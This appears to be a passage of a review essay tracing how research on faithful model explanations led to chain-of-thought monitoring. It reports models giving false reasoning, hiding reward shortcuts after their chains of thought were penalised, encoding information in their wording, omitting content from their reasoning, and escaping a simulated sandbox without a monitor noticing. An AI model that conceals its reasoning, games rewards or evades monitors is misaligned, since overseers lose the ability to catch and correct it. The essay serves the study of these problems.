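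Admoni and colleagues then trained the models toward the best-aligned of the five explanations and away from the worst. With LIME, this raised the larger model's average rank correlation on ECQA from 0.18 to 0.21. The gains largely disappeared when they measured importance with a different method. They argue that the models had not learned to exploit quirks of LIME, because cosine similarity also improved even though they had trained only for rank correlation. But they calculated both measures from the same LIME scores, so the models could still have exploited those quirks.

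Yeo and colleagues use *activation patching* to compare which activations matter for the answer and for the explanation. They run the model on the original input, and again after replacing a few words so that the correct answer changes. They then copy the activations at one word and one layer from the original run into the altered run. The more this restores the probability of the original output, the more those activations matter. They repeat this for every word and layer to get one map of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two maps.

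They compared their scores with CC-SHAP on the datasets that Wiegreffe's team had used. On CoS-E, the instruction-trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 0.39 with patching and 0.89 with CC-SHAP, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.37 and 0.15. The two models therefore look about equally consistent when measured by patching, but the larger one looks far less consistent when measured by CC-SHAP. On e-SNLI, their CC-SHAP scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.91, well above those that Parcalabescu and Frank had reported for other models.

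Yeo and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to Shapley values, because calculating them involves inputs with many words missing, which a model rarely receives. Their own method is restricted too, because the replacement words must take up exactly as much space in the input as the originals. Like CC-SHAP, it generally gives higher scores to instruction-trained models.

### The same numbers, a different calculation

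The answer and the explanation can depend on exactly the same words even when the explanation is false. The previous section described a hypothetical model that explains its addition as carrying digits but uses another method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a real case of this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers built a partial substitute for the model from *features*, units that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced which features activated which others for a given prompt. They tested the resulting diagram by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

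When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that the sum ended in 5, because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. This is close to what Narang and colleagues had feared in 2020.

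A test of input importance would probably miss the mismatch, because both the sum and the explanation depend on 36 and 59. Comparing activations layer by layer, as Yeo's method does, is more likely to detect it, but a single similarity score would not show what the model actually calculated.

They also traced three chains of thought:

- **A real calculation.** The model had to find the square root of 0.64. It computed the square root of 64 internally, as its text indicated.
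- **A guess.** The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation.
- **Working backward.** In the trigonometry problem that Barez and colleagues cite, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and presented the resulting 0.8 as the cosine.

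In the last case, the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new answer. In the square-root problem, the final answer stayed correct when they changed the suggestion, although the model sometimes second-guessed itself.

Circuit tracing gives much more specific evidence than a similarity score, but that evidence comes from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the method captured a small fraction of the model's computation. They also began the chain-of-thought cases with a clear guess about what they would find. Jia and Mu call such work more conclusive than behavioral tests but hard to scale. They also separate the question of whether the written steps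 constrain the answer from the question of whether the steps reflect the model's computation. Their own error-planting experiment addresses only the first question, while circuit tracing can address both.

### How a biased explanation passes

In the cosine problem, the suggested answer determined both the invented value of 0.8 and the final answer of 4. A test that measured the importance of each input word would show that the suggestion strongly affected both, and this agreement would count in the explanation's favor. The same is true of Turpin and colleagues' question about Wayne Rooney, where the bias toward (A) shaped both the argument and the answer. The stronger such a bias is, the more the answer and the explanation may depend on the same parts of the input.

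The tests can detect an explanation that depends on different parts of the input than the answer does, but they miss one that depends on the same parts and misrepresents or omits them. This is because they don't compare what the explanation says with the important words in the input. The hint tests described earlier do make that comparison, at least for one planted cause.

The later findings therefore don't overturn the 2021 result. None of these studies repeated the two tests on T5 and got a different result. They used other models and stricter scores, and the low values they often found show that agreement can beat random masking and still be very loose. The circuit studies show that even close agreement would leave the main question open. Wiegreffe and colleagues had described their tests as a necessary sanity check, and that description has held up better than the hope that passing them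 indicated a potential for faithful explanations.

Comparing internal concepts instead of input words does not make the condition much stronger. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, among cases with above-median overlap, removing the shared concepts had an above-median effect on the answer about 54% of the time. If overlap and effect were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. Some shared concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

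## What changed when models were trained to reason at length?

A typical rationale in e-SNLI is one sentence long, while a reasoning model may write hundreds of steps before it answers. Du and colleagues split Qwen3's responses to mathematics problems at every blank line and counted dozens to more than 100 steps with thinking mode off, and hundreds to more than 1,000 with it on. Text this long can do things that a one-sentence justification can't. Most of the seemingly new worries this raises have a forerunner in the rationale research, sometimes only as a hypothetical example.

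### More computation, whatever the text says

A longer text gives a model more computation whatever the words are, so a model could in principle write sensible-looking steps while using that computation for something it never writes down. Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with rows of dots, extending a test that Wei and colleagues had run in 2022. Accuracy did not rise, and it fell slightly on some tasks, including TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning.

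A written step adds computation, but it also records a result that later steps can use. A model that adds 29 and 57 can write down the carried 1 and use it in the next step. Dots contain no results, so although the model can run many calculations in parallel, each must finish within one pass through its layers. Dots can therefore help only with problems that split into short, independent parts, and only if the model has learned to use them.

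Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman met both conditions in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). One of their tasks was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, which a model can do by checking many combinations at once. With dots, their models solved problems they could not solve when answering immediately, but they learned to do so only from specially designed training examples. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that some recent general-purpose models also solved more mathematics problems without written reasoning if the prompt contained filler text or repeated the question. Older models did not benefit. Lanham's result was therefore correct for the model tested, but not for language models in general.

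Recent models can also do much more without writing out their reasoning. For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

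A change in architecture may be part of the reason. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth". This generally means that a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a word, so it can do multi-step work without writing any text. The *Ceiling of a Task* proof described earlier relies on this computation before each word being short, and as it gets longer, less of the work has to appear in the chain of thought.

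Nye and colleagues had already justified their scratchpad in 2021 by the computation it allowed, but the scratchpad was useful because of the results written in it. The rationale researchers had little reason to ask whether meaningless text would work as well, since explanations hardly raised accuracy. Their work anticipated hidden computation less than any of the other later worries.

### Information hidden in the wording

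A model might also encode useful information in a chain's punctuation or choice of words, where readers don't notice it. Lanham and colleagues suggested two ways training on human feedback could encourage this. If the training rewards correct answers but also favors short responses, a model gains by packing more information into fewer words. A model also gains by disguising any content that the training penalizes.

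In their paraphrase test, described earlier, rewording the opening of a chain left accuracy almost unchanged, so the reasoning's usefulness probably didn't depend on its exact wording. They paraphrased only the opening because the last sentences usually state the answer, which any good paraphrase would preserve. The original model then wrote the rest of each chain and could have put back any hidden information the paraphrase had removed. A paraphrase also usually keeps the choice and order of the facts, which could contain hidden information too.

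This resembles the older worry that a rationale can covertly encode the answer, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations. In their case, the selector has already computed the answer and the predictor has not, so a simple code for "positive" or "negative" is useful. In a chain of thought, the same model writes and reads the text, so encoding an answer it had already computed would help little. Encoding unfinished work, such as a carried digit, would help more. The hidden message would therefore contain steps toward an answer, and a reader who knew the answer might still not recognize the message.

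That difference affects which tests can detect the message. Jacovi and Goldberg's test, which predicted decisions from the pattern of highlighting, works only if that pattern reveals the decision. The paraphrase test works without the experimenter knowing what the hidden message is about, but it detects only messages that make answers more accurate. In both cases, the danger arises because training rewards a correct answer produced from the text without requiring the text to mean the same thing to the model as it does to a person.

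### Rewarding only the answer

Most rationale models learned by copying human explanations, and Narang and colleagues feared that this would teach them to produce reasonable-sounding explanations regardless of their real reasons. Reasoning models also start by learning from human text, but the reinforcement learning that follows rewards correct final answers and, in its simplest form, ignores the steps. It favors whatever text helps the model reach the answer, whether or not that text sounds like a human justification or accurately reports the model's reasons. This should make the answer depend more on the text, but it doesn't make the text complete.

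Models can keep giving false explanations even when training doesn't reward imitation. When Anthropic rewarded a model for following hints to wrong answers, as described earlier, the model often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right. In Anthropic's example, the model has to choose which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases the risk of cancer, and the hint suggests fish. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint. Imitation may still have contributed, because the model had probably learned from human text how to argue for a given answer before this training began.

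Still, reasoning models did better in the first comparisons. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, James Chua and Owain Evans (2025) studied cases where a cue, such as a professor's opinion, changed a model's answer. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. The other reasoning models they tested also did better than non-reasoning ones. Another experiment suggested that training with reward models, networks that score how good a response looks, makes explanations less faithful.

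Lanham and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2023. They thought a model trained only to predict text might rely more on its own reasoning than one trained to please human raters, and they recommended testing other kinds of training. The old argument about imitation may therefore be partly wrong about which part of training makes reasoning unfaithful. Models learn to write justifications by copying human text, but rewarding responses for looking good may do more to make those justifications unfaithful. However, the evidence is limited to cues in multiple-choice questions, and the later hint experiments show that reasoning models still leave out many influences on their answers.

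Du and colleagues compared the reasoning of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on and off. With thinking mode on, a smaller share of steps clearly changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. But there were many more steps, so the chain as a whole may not have mattered less.

The mode also affected how the model reached wrong answers. With thinking mode on, its chance of giving the eventual wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of wrong responses, while in 24% a single step accounted for at least half of the rise. With thinking mode off, such sudden rises occurred in 48% to 56% of wrong responses, depending on the model's size, most often at the step stating the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that without thinking mode, the model often invents a wrong answer at the very end. With thinking mode on, readers will less often find a single step where the reasoning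 went wrong. The study compares two modes of the same model, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It also excluded responses of more than 600 steps, which removed 19% of those with thinking mode on.

Training on outcomes without human rationales was not new. Lei and colleagues' beer-review system had learned from its own prediction errors which words to select, and the pattern of its highlighting revealed more about its decisions than did the pattern from Jain and colleagues' method, which trained the selector and the classifier separately. This could have a harmless cause, but it would be expected if training for accuracy lets a rationale acquire private signals. A reasoning model has far more room to drift because it can write any text, whereas Lei and colleagues' system could only choose words from a review.

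### Training that reaches the text

Developers can also train the chain of thought directly, for example by penalizing a model when it writes about cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (solutions that earn a reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

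Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

These numbers measure different things. Suppose that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, so that for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

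| Per 100 shortcuts at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% fall in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates the drop in mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the model still mentioned most of them but more briefly. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

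Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the text, rather than longer training alone, caused the decline. Both observations come from small-scale training outside any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar effect in 2025. When they penalized a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

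A close forerunner was Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 thought experiment about a "dominant selector", which hides the word that determined its verdict because people would not cite that word. Training the rationale to look acceptable hides the real reason and leaves the decision unchanged. The same thing happened during training in Google's run, and the researchers could measure how much information the reasoning no longer revealed by comparing it with the solutions.

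Developers may still have reason to train the text. Hase and Potts trained explanations for simulatability, which rewards a model for revealing an influence, whereas Google's accidental penalty rewarded leaving one out. Process supervision, which rewards a model for good individual steps, may improve safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in an issue brief that it could be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less useful for oversight.

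### From explaining decisions to catching misbehavior

People's reasons for reading the text have also changed. Ehsan's Frogger program explained its moves to people watching the game, and Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who relies on a prediction. By 2025, many safety researchers wanted to read chains of thought to notice when a model was about to do something harmful. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

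Monitoring doesn't require a fully faithful chain of thought. Suppose a company asks a software agent to repair a program, and the agent writes that it will delete the test that keeps failing. A monitor can stop the agent based on that sentence, even if the rest of the chain leaves out half of the agent's reasons or misstates why it chose this plan. A rejected loan applicant, by contrast, needs to know every factor that affected the decision.

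In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues gave two reasons to expect such warnings. When a task is hard enough, a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so its plan must appear in the text. Models also tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to. The first reason is stronger, and it fits the finding that a chain of thought constrains the answer most when the model needs it. Anthropic made a related point about its own discouraging hint results, noting that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid writing down its true reasoning.

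An explanation method that works 99% of the time may be good enough for most users, but it is useless for monitoring if the other 1% contains all the dangerous cases. Researchers therefore have to test monitoring methods on misbehavior specifically.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how well a monitor could predict particular properties of a model's behavior. They found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not make monitoring much harder. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. Lanham and colleagues had likewise suggested choosing a less capable model where faithfulness matters.

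The approach is close to simulatability, except that the observer predicts only whether a certain kind of behavior has occurred. It also partly answers Jacovi and Goldberg's question of when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. When explanations are used to catch a particular kind of misbehavior, researchers can measure how much of it a monitor catches and how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

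More recent evidence is less reassuring. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to warn that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. One example is the 40-minute mathematics result, which weakens the argument that a model must write down its work on a hard task.

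The same tests examined whether models can leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技. AISI had no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. The trend is also not uniform. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still has more control over its chain of thought than any current one. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

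Astra's release in September 2026 had already made this a public dispute. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models that may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability, which asked developers to report this kind of change. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) considers chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect but objects to making it harder. That position is consistent, because a monitor that misses some cases can still prevent harm.

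Monitors that see only a model's actions can also miss misbehavior. AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Even with its developer's safeguards off, the model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

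## Did chain-of-thought researchers build on the rationale work or rediscover it?

Reference lists, shared authors and reused datasets suggest that chain-of-thought researchers took their definition of faithfulness from the rationale literature but probably reinvented several of its tests. This evidence is needed because similarity between two experiments doesn't show that one influenced the other. Early answering, for example, resembles the deletion tests for extractive rationales, but Lanham and colleagues might have taken the idea from those tests, heard it from someone else or thought of it themselves.

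### What the early papers cited

Wei and colleagues knew the rationale literature when they introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 and contrasted their method with the explanations of Narang and others.

Two papers made faithfulness a prominent question the next year, one by Turpin and colleagues and one by Lanham and colleagues. Both rely on Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition. Turpin and colleagues also cite the 2020 paper by Hase and colleagues for simulatability, so they acknowledge a link between their hint test and the earlier work.

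Lanham and colleagues cite 43 works. The list does not include e-SNLI, Camburu's search for contradictions, the ERASER benchmark, Wiegreffe's tests of association or Hase's work on simulatability. Only five of the 43 are earlier works on explanation:

- Two papers from 2019 support the point that people need explanations in high-stakes settings such as medicine.
- A 2017 paper on explainable AI in medicine is the source for the idea of post-hoc reasoning.
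- Jacovi and Goldberg supply the definition of faithfulness.
- Ling and colleagues appear only as the source of AQuA, the set of algebra problems.

Three other references are to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. One is a post in which Leo Gao used Shapley values to show that some parts of a chain of thought affect the answer much more than others. Parcalabescu and Frank used the same technique later that year to compare answers with explanations. In their review of related work, which starts in 2022, Lanham and colleagues mention no earlier experiment on whether an explanation affects a prediction.

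### A second origin in AI alignment

The LessWrong references point to another source of these ideas, research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In an August 2022 LessWrong post called *Externalized reasoning oversight*, Tamera Lanham proposed having language models reason in text and checking that text for reasoning their developers would not approve of, such as plans to deceive people or gain power. For this to work, researchers would need tests of whether the reasoning was authentic, models that passed those tests, and a way to oversee what the models wrote.

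The post drew on recent methods for getting models to write out their reasoning, including chain-of-thought prompting, scratchpads and Creswell and colleagues' work on separating the selection of facts from inference. It also borrowed from alignment research the practice of proposing a solution and then looking for cases where it would fail. One suggestion was to train a second network to predict the answer from the model's activations partway through the reasoning, and to penalize the model whenever the prediction was correct. That would discourage the hidden first guess that Wiegreffe and colleagues had described two years earlier.

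Lanham used the term "authenticity", which the post defined only vaguely. By July 2023, Lanham and colleagues were writing about "faithfulness" in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The project therefore seems to have picked up the rationale researchers' vocabulary after it had begun.

The idea of corrupting a chain of thought could also have come from outside the rationale literature. A reader of the post suggested it by analogy with recent experiments that located facts inside language models. Lanham had already drafted some tests but kept them in a separate document, behind a simple puzzle, so that web scrapers would not add them to the training data of future models. The post doesn't show where those first tests came from.

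Alignment researchers had access to a summary of the rationale work 16 months before Lanham's post. Hase and Shen (2021) published *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* on the Alignment Forum, a site closely linked to LessWrong. It described e-SNLI, CoS-E, Narang's T5 system, leakage-adjusted simulatability and Camburu's contradictions. Hase and Shen called natural-language explanations a critical area for AI safety and noted that nobody quite knew how to train a model to reveal its internal reasoning truthfully. They also warned that scoring explanations by their similarity to human ones could reward deceptive methods.

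Hase and Shen complained that subfields of machine learning "often don't cite one another", even when their methods are extremely similar. They were writing about conferences on language, vision and general machine learning, but the same thing later happened between rationale research and chain-of-thought research.

Later work still showed its origins in alignment research. Turpin presented the hint experiments as a contribution to Lanham's research program. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits papers on prompting from 2021 and 2022 for the hope that language models would be easier to understand than other AI systems. Siegel and colleagues cite Lanham's 2022 post for the idea of scanning explanations for bias, deception or power-seeking.

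### People and datasets on both sides

Four researchers connect the two literatures especially closely.

Samuel Bowman was the first author of SNLI, the dataset to which Camburu and colleagues added explanations to create e-SNLI. He also co-authored both 2023 papers and Anthropic's 2025 hint study, and he endorsed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. He is an obvious person from whom the chain-of-thought researchers could have learned about e-SNLI. But he did not write e-SNLI, and his role in the early-answering paper was to give feedback. Lanham and colleagues state that Lanham led the project, drafted the paper and did all the experimental work.

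Peter Hase connects the rationale work to chain-of-thought research more directly. He led the 2020 work on simulatability and co-wrote both the 2021 summary for alignment readers and Anthropic's hint study. His 2026 work with Christopher Potts continues the training experiments from 2020.

Oana-Maria Camburu led the work on e-SNLI and on contradictory explanations. She later co-authored Atanasova's 2023 paper on the word-insertion test and the follow-up by Siegel and colleagues.

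Ana Marasović worked with Wiegreffe on whether answers and rationales come from associated processes. She also co-authored Bentham's 2024 critique of early answering and the parameter-removal test by Tutek and colleagues, which helps explain why the test closely resembles what the critique proposed.

Shared datasets are weaker evidence that chain-of-thought researchers built on the rationale work. Ling and colleagues built AQuA to study rationales, and it later had a high early-answering score in tests by Lanham and colleagues. But those tests needed only its questions and answer options, not the human-written solutions that had made it a rationale dataset, and Lanham and colleagues describe it only as algebra word problems of varying difficulty.

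### What a citation can and cannot prove

A missing citation shows only that the authors did not acknowledge a work. They may have read it and forgotten it, or learned its main idea from a colleague or another paper. Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 article reviews earlier tests of faithfulness, so anyone who read past its definition of the term would have learned how researchers had been evaluating explanations.

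The presence of a citation can also mislead. The reference to Ling and colleagues is for a dataset, not an idea about rationales. A reference may not even show that the citing author looked closely at the paper. Young, for example, lists the parameter-removal paper by Tutek and colleagues under the names of three people who did not write it.

A dated record of how an idea developed would be better evidence of independent invention. Lanham's 2022 post is the closest thing to one here, because it starts from different sources, uses a different term and has a different purpose. It makes it more likely that the 2023 tests were invented independently, but doesn't establish this for any particular test. Removing something to see whether it matters is also a common method in science, so two groups could easily have applied it to explanations independently.

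In the table, "probably independent" means that the later paper does not cite the earlier one and the two share no authors. "Unclear" means that they share no authors, but it is not established whether either influenced the other.

| Earlier lesson | Earlier work | Later counterpart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing explanation can be unfaithful | Jacovi and Goldberg's first paper | Turpin and colleagues; Lanham and colleagues | Cited: both use its definition |
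| An explanation should help an observer predict the model | Hase and colleagues | Turpin's hint test; training by Hase and Potts | Cited by both; the second also has a shared author, Hase |
| The answer and the explanation may come from different processes | Wiegreffe and colleagues | Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP; Tutek's parameter removal | Cited for CC-SHAP; shared author, Marasović, for parameter removal |
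| A model can explain before it predicts | Camburu's e-SNLI pipeline | Comparison of both orders by Siegel and colleagues | Cited; shared author, Camburu |
| Written steps can produce the answer | Ling and colleagues | AQuA results of Lanham and colleagues | Cited, but only for the dataset |
| Deleting a real reason should weaken the prediction | DeYoung and colleagues (ERASER) | Early answering | Probably independent |
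| A model may settle on an answer before explaining it | Wiegreffe and colleagues | Tests for post-hoc reasoning by Lanham and colleagues | Probably independent |
| An explanation can carry a hidden code | Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper | Paraphrase test of Lanham and colleagues | Probably independent: they cite only the first paper |
| A planted cause gives researchers a known reason to look for | Bastings and colleagues | Turpin's hint test | Unclear |
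| Contradictions can expose faulty reasons | Camburu's search | Turpin's swapped evidence; reversed questions by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues | Unclear |

Chain-of-thought researchers built on the rationale work most clearly in their definitions and in projects that kept the same people. All three rows marked "probably independent" concern the same 2023 paper, so they are not three separate signs of a general break between the fields.

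### Papers that rejoined the two literatures

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues placed the two sets of tests in one framework. They classified ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of explanatory faithfulness, and early answering as a measure of causal faithfulness. They also noted that a chain of thought is a case of what Camburu and colleagues had called "explain then predict" in 2018.

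They then used this background to improve Atanasova's word-insertion test. A model could get a perfect score on that test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because it would never omit an inserted word. The test also ignores large changes in probability that don't change the top answer. It may count an insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51%, but not one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

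Siegel and colleagues therefore measured the impact of each inserted word by the total shift in the model's probabilities:

impact = ½ Σ |probability of a label before − probability of that label after|

Their score is the correlation between this impact and whether the explanation mentions the word. It is high only if explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. ERASER had similarly used changes in probability to score extractive rationales.

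The new score reversed one of the old test's conclusions. The table shows the results for the largest Llama 2 model when it explained after answering. The human explanations in ECQA are longer than those in CoS-E.

| Dataset | Unfaithful by the old test | Correlation between impact and mention |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looked best under the old test because its explanations repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had affected the answer. On e-SNLI, a mention was a much better indication that the word had affected the answer.

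Explaining before answering lowered the correlation on e-SNLI and raised it on ComVE at all three model sizes. The score depends only on whether a word appears in the explanation, so an illogical explanation containing that word would still pass.

The objection about repeating the input also applies to later hint studies. Anthropic and Young reported how often models acknowledged hints that had influenced them, so a model that claimed to rely on every hint would score 100%. The combined score that Hase and Potts used in 2026 avoids this problem.

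Hase and Potts also give the older research a prominent place, beginning their review of earlier work with Camburu, Hase and Wiegreffe before turning to Turpin and Lanham. They describe the e-SNLI models that explained before answering as matching the style of chain-of-thought reasoning. They compare their training method with a 2025 method by Turpin and colleagues, which rewrites chains of thought to mention hints that a monitor had missed and then trains the model on the result. Hase and Potts's method improved the monitoring score by 27 points, compared with 5 for Turpin's.

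Such reviews are not yet standard. Young, in the same year, discusses about 18 papers on chain-of-thought faithfulness and related methods, of which only Jacovi and Goldberg's is from before 2022.

This separation probably had a practical downside. Lanham and colleagues do not cite Carton's 2020 correction for what a model predicts without any evidence, and did not apply a similar one to early answering. Bentham and colleagues later devised their own normalization, which introduced new problems.
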